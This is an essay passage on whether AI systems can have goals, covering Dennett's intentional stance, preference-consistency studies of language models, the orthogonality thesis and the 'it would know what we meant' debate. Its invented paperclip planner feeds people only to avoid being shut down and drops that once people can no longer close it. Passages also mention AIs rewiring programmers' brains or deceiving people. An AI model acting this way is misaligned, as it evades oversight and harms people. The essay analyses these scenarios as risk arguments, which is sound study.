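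People still raise this objection. In October 2025 Terry Winograd, who wrote a famous early language program, gave a talk called *What's up with AI*. His slides list ten possible differences between humans and computers, including consciousness, understanding and desire, and then add "Care". He quotes an account in which caring is less like having a list of values than like already being involved with things that matter to us. Raising a child, for example, is a continuing commitment, with no definite best solution to calculate.

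In 2015 the website Edge asked scientists and writers, *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* Edward Slingerland, a professor of Asian studies at the University of British Columbia, replied that people wrongly imagine AI as a cleverer version of themselves. Slingerland compared it instead to a powerful, versatile screwdriver, and pointed out that nobody expects screwdrivers to rise up. We want our living rooms vacuumed, and we build that "want" into the machine. Natural selection gave people desires to win and dominate because those desires helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but machines have no such history. Slingerland did worry about powerful AI being used by human beings, who have that history.

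A goal that comes from outside a system may still belong to it, contrary to what he suggests. By his own account, human desires came from a process that no human controlled, and they are still ours. He needs to explain why natural selection can produce real motives and training can't, when training also selects whatever scores well.

### The argument from staying alive

The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger offers such a reason in *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023). He argues that living things are autopoietic, meaning they make and maintain themselves. A bacterium constantly rebuilds its own parts from what it takes in. If it finds no food it stops existing, so food is good for it, whatever anyone else wants. This allows it to have goals of its own. An algorithm, by contrast, pursues a target that someone else supplied and runs on hardware it did nothing to build.

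The historian David Christian, another contributor to the Edge collection, gives a similar account of where purpose comes from. To survive, organisms have to keep adjusting to changes in temperature, pressure and acidity. He thinks this adjustment, called homeostasis, creates the feeling that they have purposes.

This is the best version of the objection, because it explains what a machine lacks without relying on intuitions about feelings. Things can go well or badly for bacteria, even though they probably feel nothing, but not for a thermostat. The argument establishes that a machine has nothing at stake, but such a machine could still steer toward a result, and people in its way would have to deal with that.

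The biological difference may not be permanent either. The psychologists Jessica Tracy and Kristin Laurin, writing for Edge in the same year, imagined machines that control their own access to electricity and bandwidth and are responsible for their own survival. Under those conditions, selection could act on machines too, and the ones that lasted would be those with at least one goal about themselves, such as becoming more efficient. This is speculative, and people still supply the power and replace the broken parts.

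### The heat-seeking missile

The Future of Life Institute answers the objection with the example of a heat-seeking missile. The simplest explanation of the missile's behavior is that it has the goal of hitting its target. The institute calls this a goal "in the narrow sense", and points out that the theory that machines can't have goals wouldn't reassure someone being chased by the missile.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett worked out the theory behind this kind of answer. He described three ways to predict what something will do. We can apply the laws of physics to its parts. We can assume that it will work as its designers intended, as we do when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. Or we can take what he called the intentional stance, in which we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will do whatever serves those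 wants. Nobody can follow the circuits of a chess computer during a game, but an opponent can predict that it will take an undefended queen if doing so helps it win.

Dennett held that if this method predicts a system's behavior reliably and in detail, the system really has beliefs and desires, and there is no deeper fact to discover. He saw that this test could be too easy to pass. For example, we could say that a lectern wants to stay at the center of the civilized world and believes it is already there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we could predict that without attributing beliefs or desires to it. Attributing a goal to a system has to help us predict behavior that would otherwise be hard to predict.

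Searle and Boden would call talk of a machine's goals a useful fiction, but whether they are right makes no difference to someone playing against a chess computer.

Yudkowsky and Soares think people find this hard to accept because of two mistakes, which they describe in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, another of the online replies for their book. Anthropomorphism treats an AI as a human being, for instance by predicting revenge for years of unpaid work. Mechanomorphism treats it as a "mere machine" that can only press on blindly, like a runaway lawn mower. They think both mistakes rest on the assumption that a mind must work like a human one to work at all, and they reject both kinds of argument even when used to conclude that AI is dangerous.

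The main example is Garry Kasparov. In 1989, when he was world chess champion, he told an interviewer that the idea of a computer ever holding the title was ridiculous, because a machine would always be a tool without intuition or imagination. In February 1996, in the first game of a match against IBM's Deep Blue, the computer sacrificed a pawn to break up his pawn structure. The sacrifice would pay off only later, and Kasparov had believed that no computer could see such long-term consequences. He lost that game but won the match, then lost a rematch in 1997.

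Deep Blue chose its moves mainly by searching about 200 million positions a second, by IBM's figures. It judged each position crudely, and it had no love of chess or wish to prove itself. A human player who lost all desire to win would play terribly, but Deep Blue played well without any desire because its way of choosing moves didn't depend on it. This is good evidence that a system doesn't have to care in order to compete.

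Kasparov's account of the 1996 match also gives the other side some support. He wrote that he avoided giving the computer anything concrete to aim at, and that it drifted "planlessly" when it couldn't win material, attack the king or meet one of its other programmed priorities. So Deep Blue had the goal of winning in one sense, but its pursuit of that goal depended on nearer targets, which a good opponent could take away. Even so, Kasparov lost to it the following year.

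### What the missile leaves out

In 1890 the psychologist William James compared Romeo with iron filings. The filings move toward a magnet, but if a card is in the way, they press against it and stay there. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or looks for another way round, so the obstacle changes his route but not where he is going.

A heat-seeking missile is somewhere between the two. If the aircraft turns, the missile turns as well, and it can reach the aircraft along many different paths. But if the pilot releases a burning flare, the missile may follow that instead, because it tracks heat rather than aircraft. Observers who had only seen it hit aircraft would have described its goal wrongly. To learn what a system is aiming at, we have to watch it in situations where the possible aims would make it behave differently.

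The missile example shows that a system can aim at a target without experiencing anything, but not that a language model has a target. A missile's aim is built into its guidance system and is the same on every flight, whereas much of what a chatbot appears to aim for comes from the text it is given. It will help one user argue for a new law and the next user argue against it, and it will write dialogue for a villain and then give kindly advice about a sick cat.

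Within a single task, language models can do quite well by James's standard. If a model can run programs and its first repair to faulty code fails, it will often try another. When Anthropic's researchers changed the rhyme that Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned, it wrote a different line to reach the new word. It is harder to say whether a model has aims that carry over from one situation to another.

How much this matters depends on which danger is meant. The paperclip story requires an AI with one final goal that it keeps for years, through every change of plan. An AI that keeps a goal only for the length of a several-day job could still do serious damage in that time, but it probably wouldn't prepare for some later opportunity. The missile example doesn't support either scenario by itself, because a missile can't choose new kinds of methods and doesn't need a plan.

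### Asking models what they prefer

One sign of a stable aim is consistent choice. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. They might pay a penny to swap juice for coffee, another to swap coffee for tea, and a third to swap tea for juice, leaving them with the drink they started with and three pennies less. An agent whose choices form a cycle like this can't work steadily toward anything. Choices without such cycles are called transitive.

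In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested language models for this kind of consistency. They wrote about 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, including gains of money, events in the world and changes to the AI itself. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it preferred. There are nearly 125,000 possible pairs, so they used a sample. They asked about each pair in both orders because models often favor whichever option comes first.

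They then looked for a set of utilities, numbers that say how much the model values each outcome, that would account for its choices. A model doesn't always answer the same way, so each utility is a bell curve with an average μ and a spread σ. The predicted chance that the model picks A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>) / √(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. An invented case shows how this can fail. Suppose A averages 1 point above B, B averages 1 point above C, and each σ² is 0.5. The model should pick A over B 84% of the time, B over C 84% of the time, and A over C about 98% of the time. If it actually picked A over C only 60% of the time, no choice of averages and spreads could make all three figures fit.

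The larger and more capable the model, the better its choices fitted such a set of utilities. A model that answered three pairwise questions at random would produce a circle a quarter of the time. For the largest models, Mazeika and colleagues put the chance below 1%. The models also tended to value a gamble at about the average value of its possible results, weighted by probability. In open-ended questions, the largest models gave the answer with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time.

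Some of the values were ones no developer would have chosen. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If this reflects a real preference, training produced it without anyone specifying it, which is hard to reconcile with the comparison to a screwdriver.

There are good reasons to doubt that it does. The models had to pick one of two options, so they couldn't directly answer that all lives count equally. Combining the two orders also has a drawback, because a model that always picks the first option comes out as indifferent. That is fair as an average, but in any actual conversation the model's choice would depend entirely on which option the user mentioned first.

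Other researchers have found that models' expressed views change with the way people ask. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave models a popular online test in which people agree or disagree with political statements. The models' answers differed substantively depending on whether and how the prompt forced them to choose, and on how it paraphrased the statements. They changed again when the models could write freely. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the cultural values models expressed were highly unstable across formats, and that a model's position on some values didn't predict its position on others. They warned that a narrow experiment can mislead people about what a model favors.

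These results contradict Mazeika's less directly than they seem to, because a model can be consistent across hundreds of questions in one format and give a different, equally consistent set of answers in another. Human choices also depend on wording. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described two programs for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they said that the safer program would save 200, 72% of people chose it, but only 22% did when they said that 400 would die under it. People still have goals, though, and they keep working toward some of them, such as looking after their children, however anyone describes them. Surveys don't show whether a model has anything similar.

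Consistent answers also don't prove that a model wants something. A model asked which of two cities is larger will give transitive answers too, but it doesn't want cities to be large. Its choices between outcomes might likewise reflect what it has learned about how people, or helpful assistants, usually answer. The open-ended questions help address this, but most of the evidence is still about what models write when asked to choose. A better test would give a model long tasks in which an aim it has expressed elsewhere conflicts with the easiest way to finish.

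All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for the systems of late 2026. The trend Mazeika reported, that consistency rises with ability, may be more informative than any single score. If that trend holds, the instability of older models is little reassurance about newer ones.

### Where the disagreement is about a word

Boden and the Future of Life Institute could agree on every fact about the missile: it feels nothing, somebody else gave it its target, and it turns when the aircraft turns. They use the word "goal" differently, and no experiment could show that either is using it wrongly. Boden puts "goals" in quotation marks when she applies the word to computers, because she thinks a real goal has to matter to whoever has it, while the institute uses the word to describe behavior.

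The dispute is no longer only about words when Boden concludes that robots won't take over because they won't want to. If "want" requires feeling, the premise may well be true, but we can't infer from it what a robot will do. If "want" only means steering toward a result, a lack of feeling isn't evidence for the premise, and it needs some. Conscious Entities' *Meh bots* (2018), a blogger's reply to the lecture behind her essay, agreed that no current computer has anything really like human motivation, but objected that she didn't convincingly explain why human motives are special or why computers couldn't have them. Slingerland's question about why an AI would want to take over the world is ambiguous in the same way.

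Jaeger's argument is also partly about a word, since he reserves "agency" for things that make and maintain themselves. But he makes a claim about performance too, that algorithms work only in a "small world" of well-defined problems, while organisms cope with a large world in which most problems are undefined. That claim can be tested. Rising scores on ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions, count somewhat against it, although each game still has a definite way to win. The failures of AI agents at open-ended research fit his claim better.

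The Future of Life Institute calls consciousness irrelevant to AI risk. Consciousness doesn't change how much damage a particular act does, but it may affect which acts a machine performs. Tracy and Laurin suggest that a sense of self could allow machines to feel empathy and so give them a reason not to harm us. If they are right, a machine without experience might be more dangerous than one with it, even though some people find the lack of experience reassuring. Their suggestion is a guess, and many people with a sense of self have treated others badly.

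Someone could also argue that only a being with feelings can keep to an aim for years, because feelings bring it back to the aim after every distraction. This is a claim about behavior, not about the meaning of the word "goal". Deep Blue doesn't refute it, since a chess game lasts a few hours and the rules define winning. If the claim is true, AI agents should stray from their aims more as tasks get longer and less well defined, even when they have good notes and plenty of skill.

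## The answer that high intelligence can serve almost any goal

In a video for the YouTube channel Computerphile, Robert Miles described an extremely capable AI whose only goal is to collect stamps, and which ends up turning everything it can reach into stamps. Some viewers replied that the machine was stupid, or in Miles's paraphrase "kind of like an idiot", because a superintelligence wouldn't overlook the obvious fact that stamps don't matter much. Others said that nothing counts as highly intelligent unless it has complex goals or can choose its own.

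In other versions of the objection, people say that a clever machine would surely get bored of making the same thing forever, or would know that its makers never meant it to go that far. The usual answer to all of these is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that being very intelligent doesn't commit a mind to any particular goal.

### What the thesis claims

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He meant that if intelligence and final goals were the two axes of a graph, at right angles to each other, an agent could exist at more or less any point on it. By "intelligence" he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. His examples of possible goals include calculating digits of pi indefinitely and counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

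"More or less" allows for some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also noted that a goal may have to be built into how an agent makes decisions before we can say the agent has it.

The thesis fits with Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, an AI could learn any fact and still keep its goal. But Bostrom argued that the thesis could hold even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, because an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

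Bostrom also limited his claim to intelligence, not rationality, a word some philosophers use for something more demanding. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his own pain and pleasure in the normal way, except that he never cares about what he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom took no side and said only that such a man could be an excellent planner. The man might, for example, efficiently schedule all his dental work for Tuesdays.

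Bostrom's Oxford colleague Armstrong defended a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, because he thought the thesis "taken literally, is false". He excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that took twenty years to look up. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

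Armstrong then listed what someone who denies this has to believe. There must be some goal for which no effective agent could exist, so a society with huge resources, a million years and every incentive to build one would fail, and no course of reinforcement learning could ever produce one. He found these claims extraordinarily strong. They do sound strong, but they all follow from the first, as he says himself, and the same list applies to anything that really is impossible, such as a perpetual-motion machine. The list is a problem for a critic who merely finds paperclips a silly goal, but not for one who has a principle that rules such agents out, as some moral philosophers think they have.

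### Why Miles thinks a final goal can't be stupid

Miles's reply to his viewers also begins with Hume, who noticed that statements about what is the case differ in kind from statements about what ought to be. If it is snowing, and it is cold when it snows, then it is cold outside. But it doesn't follow that you ought to put on a coat. That conclusion needs another premise, such as that you ought not to freeze to death, and if someone asks why not, the answer needs yet another. We can't derive an "ought" from any number of facts without assuming at least one "ought" first.

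Miles then defines intelligence as whatever lets an agent choose actions that get it what it wants. In practice this means being good at questions of fact, such as how the world works and what would happen if the agent took a given action. On this account, beliefs, actions and instrumental goals can all be stupid. Seeing a snowman outside and concluding that the day is warm is a stupid belief because it conflicts with the evidence. Going out in the snow without a coat is a stupid action for someone who wants to keep warm, but a sensible one for someone who wants to cool down after a sauna. Finding a pogo stick is a stupid instrumental goal for someone who wants to visit a distant town, though it might be a good one for someone who wants to have fun.

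An agent's final goal isn't a step toward anything else, so Miles says there is nothing to judge it against. When stamp collecting seems stupid to us, we are judging it by how well it gets people what they want, and it does that badly. The stamp collector could call our goals stupid for the same reason, since pursuing them produces very few stamps.

This is a good answer to the viewers, who had judged the machine by human aims without noticing, but it doesn't prove quite as much as Miles suggests. A person who loves both gambling and their children can judge one by how much it harms the other, so one final goal can look foolish in light of the others. This kind of conflict is impossible only for an agent with a single final goal, like the stamp collector. Miles also assumes that there is no standard outside the agent for judging its final goals, which many philosophers dispute.

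Hume's point is also about logic, that certain conclusions don't follow from certain premises, whereas the viewers were predicting what a machine would do. People sometimes come to care about new things after learning facts, whether or not they could set out the change as a valid argument. To predict that a machine would keep its goal however much it learned, Miles needs a claim about how minds change.

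One analogy for changing your final goal is willingly taking a pill that would make you want to murder your children. You would refuse the pill because of what you care about now. In the same way, an AI whose goal is to collect stamps would decide against giving up that goal because it would predict a future with fewer stamps.

The pill example is a strong reason to expect that an agent with a clear goal wouldn't choose to drop it. It applies less to changes the agent doesn't choose, such as further training by its developers. Bostrom gives exceptions even among chosen changes. For example, an agent that nobody trusts might make keeping its promises one of its final goals, if others could check that it had done so, so that they would be willing to deal with it. Miles allows for "bizarre edge cases", but he also says that any goal an agent rationally decides to change wasn't a final goal after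 all. That would make his claim true by definition, so we couldn't use it to predict what a machine will do.

### Aliens who pay for paperclips

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI, gives a thought experiment that relies on less philosophy. Aliens arrive and credibly offer us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. Responding would pose no special intellectual difficulty. People would work out where to get the metal and how to build the factories, and they would remember to grow food, because workers need to eat to keep making paperclips. The entry argues that if minds can do this reasoning for pay, another mind could do it simply because it wants paperclips.

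The entry distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, for almost any goal, some possible mind is highly intelligent and pursues it. In the strong form, such a mind also needn't be twisted or handicapped, and one that wanted paperclips could be at least as good at making them as an equally capable mind that was doing it for the money. According to the entry, the strong form would be false if a mind could go on wanting paperclips only when something prevented it from noticing how pointless they are, and if that blind spot made it a worse planner than the paid one. The thesis could therefore be false, though its defenders sometimes present it as obvious.

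In one of the online replies for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a person who desperately needs to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed their family. That person won't switch to something else just because the cubes are dull, unless it pays as well. Armstrong gives the example of someone with a gun to their head, who may put great effort and skill into whatever the gunman wants, even though the gun hasn't changed how intelligent they are.

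These cases show that people can be very good at producing things they see no point in. But the seller cares about the family and the hostage about staying alive, and neither goal is pointless. A skeptic could say that the sensible goal behind the silly one keeps the effort going. To answer that, Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that calculations about how to make cubes could directly control what a machine does, without serving any further goal. It is hard to see what would prevent this, but the seller example doesn't establish it.

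If Anyone Builds It's *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?* answers the objection about boredom by arguing that boredom and fun come from human biology and ancestry, and that not every possible mind cares about fun. An AI that makes cubes forever isn't mistaken about how to enjoy itself, because it was never trying to enjoy itself.

Somebody might reply that boredom is useful because it gets people to give up on things that aren't working and try something new, so a machine without it might get stuck on its first idea. Arbital's entry answers a similar objection about curiosity by arguing that a paperclip maximizer without curiosity would still study electromagnetism if it expected the knowledge to lead to more paperclips later. By the same reasoning, it would drop a method of making paperclips that had stopped working. It needs some way to give up on failing methods, but it doesn't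 need to get tired of its goal.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further and call it "vanishingly unlikely" that an AI would care about having fun. The argument doesn't support that much confidence. Language models learn from human writing, including many complaints about tedious work. An agent built on such a model might pick up something that resembles boredom, or it might only learn to produce similar complaints.

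### A planner whose goal can be swapped

A small invented example makes the claim more exact. A planner has to choose between two uses for a piece of land, and it predicts the following results:

| Plan | Paperclips made | People fed |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | 900 | 10 |
| Farm | 5 | 800 |

Suppose an AI planner predicts the results of two plans, one for a paperclip factory and one for a farm. It chooses the factory if it ranks plans by the number of paperclips made, and the farm if it ranks them by the number of people fed. It makes the same predictions with the same skill in both cases. Knowing more about engineering and agriculture would improve both plans, but it wouldn't determine which measure the planner uses to rank them.

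Suppose the paperclip planner learns that people find paperclips pointless. A good planner would take this into account, but it ranks plans by expected paperclips, so the discovery can affect its choice only by changing that number. For example, people who think the factory is pointless might close it before it makes anything. If the chance of that is 30%, the factory's expected output falls from 900 to 630, which is still far more than 5. The planner would switch to the farm only if it thought the chance of closure was above 99.4%.

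It would probably look for a third plan first. Suppose the factory could include a canteen that feeds 300 people. The canteen would take up space and reduce output to 700 paperclips, but it would make the factory so popular that nobody would close it. Since 700 is more than 630, the planner would build the canteen. Its reason would be to make more paperclips, though an observer might conclude that it had come to see that people matter more than paperclips. If people lost the power to close the factory, the original plan would again be worth 900, and the planner would remove the canteen.

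A planner whose goal gives some weight to people could still cause this problem, but in this example a modest weight would prevent it. If the planner valued each person fed at two paperclips, the farm would score 1,605, the factory with the canteen 1,300 and the plain factory at most 920. The choice then depends on how much weight the goal gives to people, and more accurate predictions don't determine that weight.

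A critic might caution against reading too much into an example like this, because the goal was deliberately put in a separate place where it could be swapped. That objection is fair. Armstrong admits that the thesis is "trivially true" for agents built this way, and he points out that neural networks and people are not. No one can inspect a language model and find a line that specifies its goal.

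To cover such systems, Armstrong imagines an "Oracle", a superintelligent AI that does nothing but answer questions accurately, including questions about the consequences of an action. Suppose it were connected to a much simpler AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The simpler AI could ask which of its options would lead to the most paperclips and then take that one, so the pair would act as a superintelligence with a paperclip goal. Anyone who thinks a superintelligence can't have such a goal therefore has to say that nobody could ever build an Oracle, or that it would refuse to answer.

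Today's chatbots are far from being Oracles, but like an Oracle, a chatbot can use the same weights to help one user plan a factory and another plan a farm. A critic can reply that superhuman prediction might need an agent that decides for itself what is worth investigating, and that such an agent might not answer every question it is asked. Armstrong says his arguments don't prove the thesis for systems people could build, though he thinks they make it more likely.

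### Sisyphus and the man who counts grass

The planner wants paperclips only in the sense that it ranks plans by how many paperclips they would produce. Philosophers who write about the meaning of life have considered cases in which someone wholeheartedly wants something that seems to have no value.

In Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill forever, and each time it reaches the top it rolls back down. In *The Meaning of Life*, Taylor (1967) imagines that the gods take pity on Sisyphus and put a substance in his veins that makes him want only to roll stones. He will now have exactly what he wants for eternity. Taylor observes that although Sisyphus no longer minds the work, it is as pointless as before, because the stone still rolls back and nothing comes of it.

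Later in the essay, Taylor partly changes his mind. He imagines that the stones stay at the top and Sisyphus builds them into a beautiful temple that lasts forever. The work now has a point, but once it is finished, Sisyphus can only look at the temple for the rest of eternity. Taylor thinks this would be infinitely boring. He concludes that wanting to do exactly what one is doing, a contentment he had earlier dismissed, may be the best kind of meaning a life can have.

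Wolf (2010) disagrees in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*. She thinks meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", so people have to love what they do and it has to be worth loving. The blog post *Susan Wolf on Meaning in Life* (2016) explains that she doesn't think fulfillment is enough by itself, even for a completely fulfilled Sisyphus. But Evers (2017) argues in *Meaning in life and the metaphysics of value* that the usual counterexamples don't show that meaning requires objective value.

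John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting the blades of grass in parks and on well-trimmed lawns. He is otherwise intelligent and earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls accepted that counting grass is good for this man. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wellbeing, welfare, utility and quality of life* uses the same example to argue the opposite. The man may make no error of logic, and he may still want to count grass after agreeing that his totals are useless and interest nobody, but the entry holds that this isn't enough to make fulfilling the desire good for him.

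These writers disagree about whether Sisyphus or the grass counter has a good or meaningful life, but none of them suggests that either man would stop if he didn't. Wolf can consistently say that rolling the stone is worthless and that Sisyphus will be rolling it again tomorrow. The viewers who called the stamp collector an idiot moved from a claim about what is worth doing to a claim about what it would do, without giving a reason. Someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis doesn't have to say that paperclips are as valuable as people, and Arbital's entry explicitly denies that the thesis implies moral relativism.

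Like the planner, though, both men are invented, and their inventors stipulated that the desire would last. Rawls said we would be surprised to meet such a person and would look for some other explanation of his behavior. The stories show that we can describe a clever mind with a worthless aim without contradicting ourselves, but they are not evidence of how common such minds would be.

### "It would know what we meant"

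Suppose developers tell a superintelligent AI to make people happy, and it decides to put everybody on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to rewards. The remaining version of the objection is that something so intelligent would surely realize that this isn't what they meant. This version is the most interesting because it doesn't require the machine to have good taste in goals.

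Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, turned this into a careful argument. A superintelligence would know that its reasoning can go wrong, since its concepts are imprecise, its information goes out of date and it sometimes has to stop a calculation early. In the story, its programmers tell it that the dopamine plan is a clear case of such an error, and it carries on anyway. Loosemore says this machine knows it is fallible yet acts as though its conclusions were infallible, and that no coherent intelligence could tolerate such a contradiction.

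His revised essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, adds that the machine is unlikely to have ignored the evidence only once. If it had reasoned like this throughout its development, it would have made too many mistakes to become superintelligent.

Rob Bensinger, who later worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had answered an earlier version of this argument in 2013. He replied that the genie knows what we meant but doesn't care. Loosemore's side argues that a machine is either too stupid to understand its instructions, and therefore harmless, or understands them and therefore obeys their spirit. Bensinger pointed out that a machine could also understand its instructions perfectly and pursue something else. A superintelligence would know what people value, but it wouldn't necessarily be guided by that knowledge.

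The paperclip planner shows where the two arguments differ. If its programmers say, "You've made a mistake, the factory will produce only four paperclips," a good planner checks the figure and, if they are right, switches to the farm. If they say, "You've made a mistake, we wanted you to feed people," the planner can agree that they wanted this, but none of its predictions was wrong, so it has nothing to correct. In the discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reader similarly suggested that an AI could be humble about all its beliefs and still have no doubts about its goal. Loosemore's contradiction arises only if the goal is itself a belief about what the programmers intended.

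Developers could try to give an AI a goal of that kind, and this is the stronger part of Loosemore's case. He proposes "checking code" that compares the AI's plans with what its programmers say they want and can always overrule the AI. Yudkowsky had objected that an AI designed to satisfy its programmers might find it easiest to rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asks why an AI that has to check its plans before acting wouldn't check that one too. He says the AI goes wrong only because Yudkowsky assumed it would put efficiency first, and that reordering its priorities would be trivial.

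Loosemore is right that an AI would ask if asking were its top priority. But that AI would be safe because its designers gave it the right goal, whereas the objection was that intelligence would make an AI safe whatever its goal. Bensinger would say that giving it the right goal is the whole problem, since the designers have to do it before the system is intelligent enough to help them.

Language models have made that part of Bensinger's reply less convincing. In 2013 he expected that programmers would have to work out how to code an understanding of human meaning, which he thought might be at least as hard as coding good values directly. Language models instead learned most of what they know about human meaning from text, and they usually understand what someone making an ordinary request wants, even though they aren't superintelligent. Developers can therefore refer to human intentions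 in training without defining them first. This makes the task easier than Bensinger feared, but the gap he described remains, because a model can know what its developers want and still have learned to do something else that scored well in training.

### What the answer leaves open

Loosemore also accused the other side of winning the argument by redefining "intelligence". He complained that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had replaced the word's ordinary meaning with one that includes relentless maximizers. Bostrom and Miles use the word in much the same way. In everyday speech, intelligence often includes some sense of what is worth doing, so many people would hesitate to call the stamp collector intelligent.

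Miles says that objectors are free not to call the stamp collector intelligent, but that if it has outwitted them at every turn, "you're still dead". This seems right as a reply about danger, because people need to know whether a machine could defeat their attempts to stop it, and they can ask that without using the word "intelligence".

Intelligence and goals can be defined separately and still be correlated, as height and weight are. Perhaps the training that makes a system good at reaching goals in an open-ended world also tends to give it certain goals, or makes some goals hard to keep. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with this, since it is about which combinations of intelligence and goals could exist, not how common they are.

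Most defenders of the thesis say that it is only a claim about what is possible. In a footnote, Bostrom distinguishes the logical possibility of combining a goal with a level of intelligence from the practical ease of doing it. Arbital's entry claims only that "there exists at least one possible agent" for a given goal. Armstrong expects a particular team to build the first human-level AIs while aiming for a narrow range of goals. He thinks the thesis matters to such a team mainly as a warning that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the thesis implies nothing about how hard it is to create an AI with one goal or another.

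This answer is a strong reply to somebody who says that no intelligent machine could have a goal as pointless as making paperclips, but it doesn't address the objection that such a machine is possible but companies are unlikely to build one. Arbital's entry argues that there are so many possible minds that almost any claim of the form "some mind is like this" is probably true, but that argument applies equally to minds devoted to human welfare. The number of possible designs is also little help in predicting which ones training will produce, because developers don't pick designs at random.

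Bostrom thought it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, like counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. That is plausible if programmers write the goal down, since "count the grains" is much shorter than a description of everything people care about. It is less clear for systems that learn from human text and ratings. Yudkowsky and Soares now think the preferences gradient descent instills most easily are complex, weird and unintended. If they are right, current methods are unlikely to produce a literal paperclip maximizer, though the goals they do produce might seem just as pointless to people.

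## The case that an intelligent system would drop a pointless goal

Several philosophers and essayists have argued that a very intelligent machine wouldn't keep a goal as pointless as making paperclips. Their arguments are more serious than the usual objection, but even if they succeed, they might not show that the machine would be safe.

### Moral facts as something to discover

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. A realist can argue that a machine able to take over the world would have to know a great deal of mathematics, and that mathematicians discover much of it by reasoning alone, including the fact that there are infinitely many prime numbers. If it is true in a similar way that suffering is bad and that paperclips are worth nothing in themselves, a machine that reasons far better than we do should discover that too. It would be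 odd for its reasoning to fail only on moral questions.

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis often reply that we can easily imagine a brilliant paperclip maximizer, but that doesn't show that a highly intelligent machine is likely to keep such a goal. We can also imagine a brilliant scientist who rejects evolution, yet nobody would predict that a machine with excellent general reasoning would reject it.

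In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, the philosopher David Chalmers wrote that if Immanuel Kant was right to link intelligence with morality, an intelligence explosion should bring a "morality explosion" with it, and we could presumably expect the resulting systems to be benign. Chalmers was only saying what would follow from Kant's view. Armstrong told Gizmodo that there are many smart war criminals, whose intelligence only helped them cause more pain. A realist could reply that even the smartest war criminal was nowhere near superintelligent.

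The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has argued that anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis as a practical guide can't regard education as a way to make people morally better. This doesn't follow, because education can improve people who already have some moral aims. A child who learns that stealing a toy makes its owner miserable may stop because the child already cares a little about other people, while a psychopath could learn the same fact and keep stealing.

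Aaronson also makes a better point about the machine in the story, which masters moral philosophy so that it can deceive people but never uses any of it to question its own goal. He accepts that this is possible but denies that it is trivial, which is a fair complaint against people who treat the thesis as obvious.

One weakness of the comparison with mathematics is that mathematicians can check one another's proofs and usually end up agreeing, while moral philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years without settling the basic questions. If people know that pain is bad partly because they have felt it, a machine without experience might also lack some of the evidence. It could read what people say about pain but might treat this only as information about people.

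### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Even a machine that discovered moral facts would still have to act on them. The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, lists three claims that would all have to be true before we could rely on this:

1. There is an objectively true morality.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
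3. Learning what it is compels such an agent to act on it.

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three claims, and the third is part of a long debate about whether moral judgments motivate people by themselves.

Internalists think that sincerely judging an act to be wrong includes having some motivation not to do it. They point out how strange it would be for someone to say "I can see that torturing him is wrong", mean it, and feel no reluctance. Externalists think the motivation comes from a separate desire, such as the desire to be a good person. Nearly everyone has a desire like that, so we rarely notice that it is separate. Externalists cite people who seem to lack it, such as someone so depressed that they feel no pull to phone a sick friend, even though they still believe they ought to.

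Internalism alone wouldn't stop a paperclip maximizer. Most internalists accept that other desires can outweigh the moral motive, since people often do things they believe are wrong. A machine that overwhelmingly wanted paperclips could feel a slight reluctance to kill people and do it anyway. Only a stronger version of internalism, in which the moral motive always wins in a sufficiently intelligent agent, would be reassuring.

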